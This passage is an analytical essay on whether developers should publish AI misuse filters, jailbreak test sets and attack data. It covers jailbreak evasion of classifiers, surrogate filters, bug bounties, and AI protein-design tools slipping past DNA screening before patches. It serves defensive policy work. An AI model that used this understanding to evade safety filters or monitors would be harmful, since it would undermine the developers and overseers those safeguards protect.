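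The provider of a hosted model sees every attempt, so it has a second chance to catch what its filters miss. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after responding. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier also makes mistakes, so these figures measure agreement between the two, and the true detection rate could be lower. But Anthropic says the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. An attacker who evades the filter may therefore still lose the account later, and the provider can train the next filter on the conversation. If the attacker had the filter's exact weights and could practise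 in private, the provider would see only the request that worked.

Evading a filter harms an attacker's results more than evading a detector harms a fake. Changing each pixel by one brightness step can get an image past a detector without a viewer noticing, but disguising a question to get it past a filter also makes it harder for the language model to answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but 49% and 32.3% when the questions were disguised with two kinds of jailbreak. Guessing would give about 25%, so an attacker who uses the second method is in effect getting help from a much weaker model. The large gap between the two methods worried the team, because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy even less.

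When a filter misses a jailbreak, the harm depends on what the attacker can do with the answer. Anthropic has proposed rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model discovers Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. It would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

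Publishing a filter's weights would mainly let more people search for jailbreaks. That would matter a great deal if the filter blocks a capability attackers can't get elsewhere, but little if it blocks information anyone can find with a search engine.

### What a developer can publish

Publishing a method helps other developers build a similar filter and helps attackers build a surrogate, though both must generate their own training data. Anthropic has also published a detailed description of what its cybersecurity filters should block. They always block requests for ransomware, are not meant to block debugging, and block penetration testing until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking. A legitimate security tester who gets a refusal can at least see from the description that it was deliberate.

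A good test set for jailbreaks contains working attacks and perhaps dangerous answers, so it can be riskier to publish than a collection of deepfakes. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had never used in training. If they published these exchanges, other developers could train on them, as with the MNW benchmark for media detectors. An independent tester can avoid both problems by keeping the attacks private and publishing the scores.

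A general filter such as Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard is useful to thousands of developers, and most of what it blocks does limited harm if it gets through once. For example, a forum that misses an abusive post can delete it later. The case for publishing these filters is about as strong as for media detectors, and perhaps stronger, because developers can add their own policies and retrain them. The main risk is that a published filter could help attackers evade closed filters that resemble it, so a company should avoid publishing a near copy of a filter that protects something more dangerous.

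Publishing the exact filter that guards a dangerous capability is much harder to justify. Hardly anyone outside the company needs to run it, since it only protects that company's model. Anthropic's production version would also be difficult to publish. Its probe only works with the internal activity of the model it guards, and its second filter is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, so running the whole system would require the weights of two commercial models.

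Testers are the people with a good reason to examine such a filter, and a company can give them access individually. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier bounty that let participants attack a filter before its release and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's filters before and after the June changes. Johnson reports that Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. However, these testers need the company's permission. FAR.AI's leaderboard usefully complements their work by comparing competing companies under the same conditions.

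### Graded disclosure in DNA screening

Biosecurity researchers have tried a formal version of graded access. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer's sequence could produce a dangerous protein. In late 2023, a team led by Microsoft began testing whether AI protein-design tools could evade these checks. The tools changed the sequences of proteins of concern, such as the poison ricin, in ways that might leave the proteins working. The team used computer predictions of each protein's shape to assess whether it might still work.

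According to *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2025), the team sent its sequences to four developers of screening software. The software failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After the developers patched it, each version missed only a few percent.

The team kept the problem secret until patches were widely in use, as security researchers often do with software flaws. It published the study in *Science* in October 2025. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how the team then divided its data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the software that produced the sequences. Researchers who want the sensitive material apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, and state who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. An expert committee reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement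 with non-disclosure terms.

The arrangement also addresses problems that informal sharing often leaves unsolved. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment so that the vetting would not depend on yearly funding. The developer of a jailbreak filter could copy much of this arrangement, for example by publishing overall results, giving vetted researchers the attacks it had collected, and letting a few testers examine the filter.

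The precedent is weaker for media detectors. The team restricted access to a collection of successful evasions and the means of making more, but it did not have to decide whether to release the screening software, so its experience is more relevant to test sets and attack code than to detectors. Applicants to IBBIS are also scientists whose institutions can vouch for them, while a community radio station that needs to check a recording the same day may have no such institution and can't wait for a committee.

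Patching worked quickly because a few developers could fix the software that many DNA companies use. But Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) notes that most screening is still voluntary and uneven, so a customer whose order one company would flag may find another that checks less carefully. Attackers can likewise choose the language model with the weakest filter.

Withholding the sequences keeps them from people who could use a finished list but not make one. A skilled group could still repeat the work with public tools, because *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* used open-source protein-design software, according to its summary. Surrogate detectors place a similar limit on the value of keeping a detector secret. A group that repeated the work would still have to get past the patched screening software and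 then make a protein that works outside a computer.
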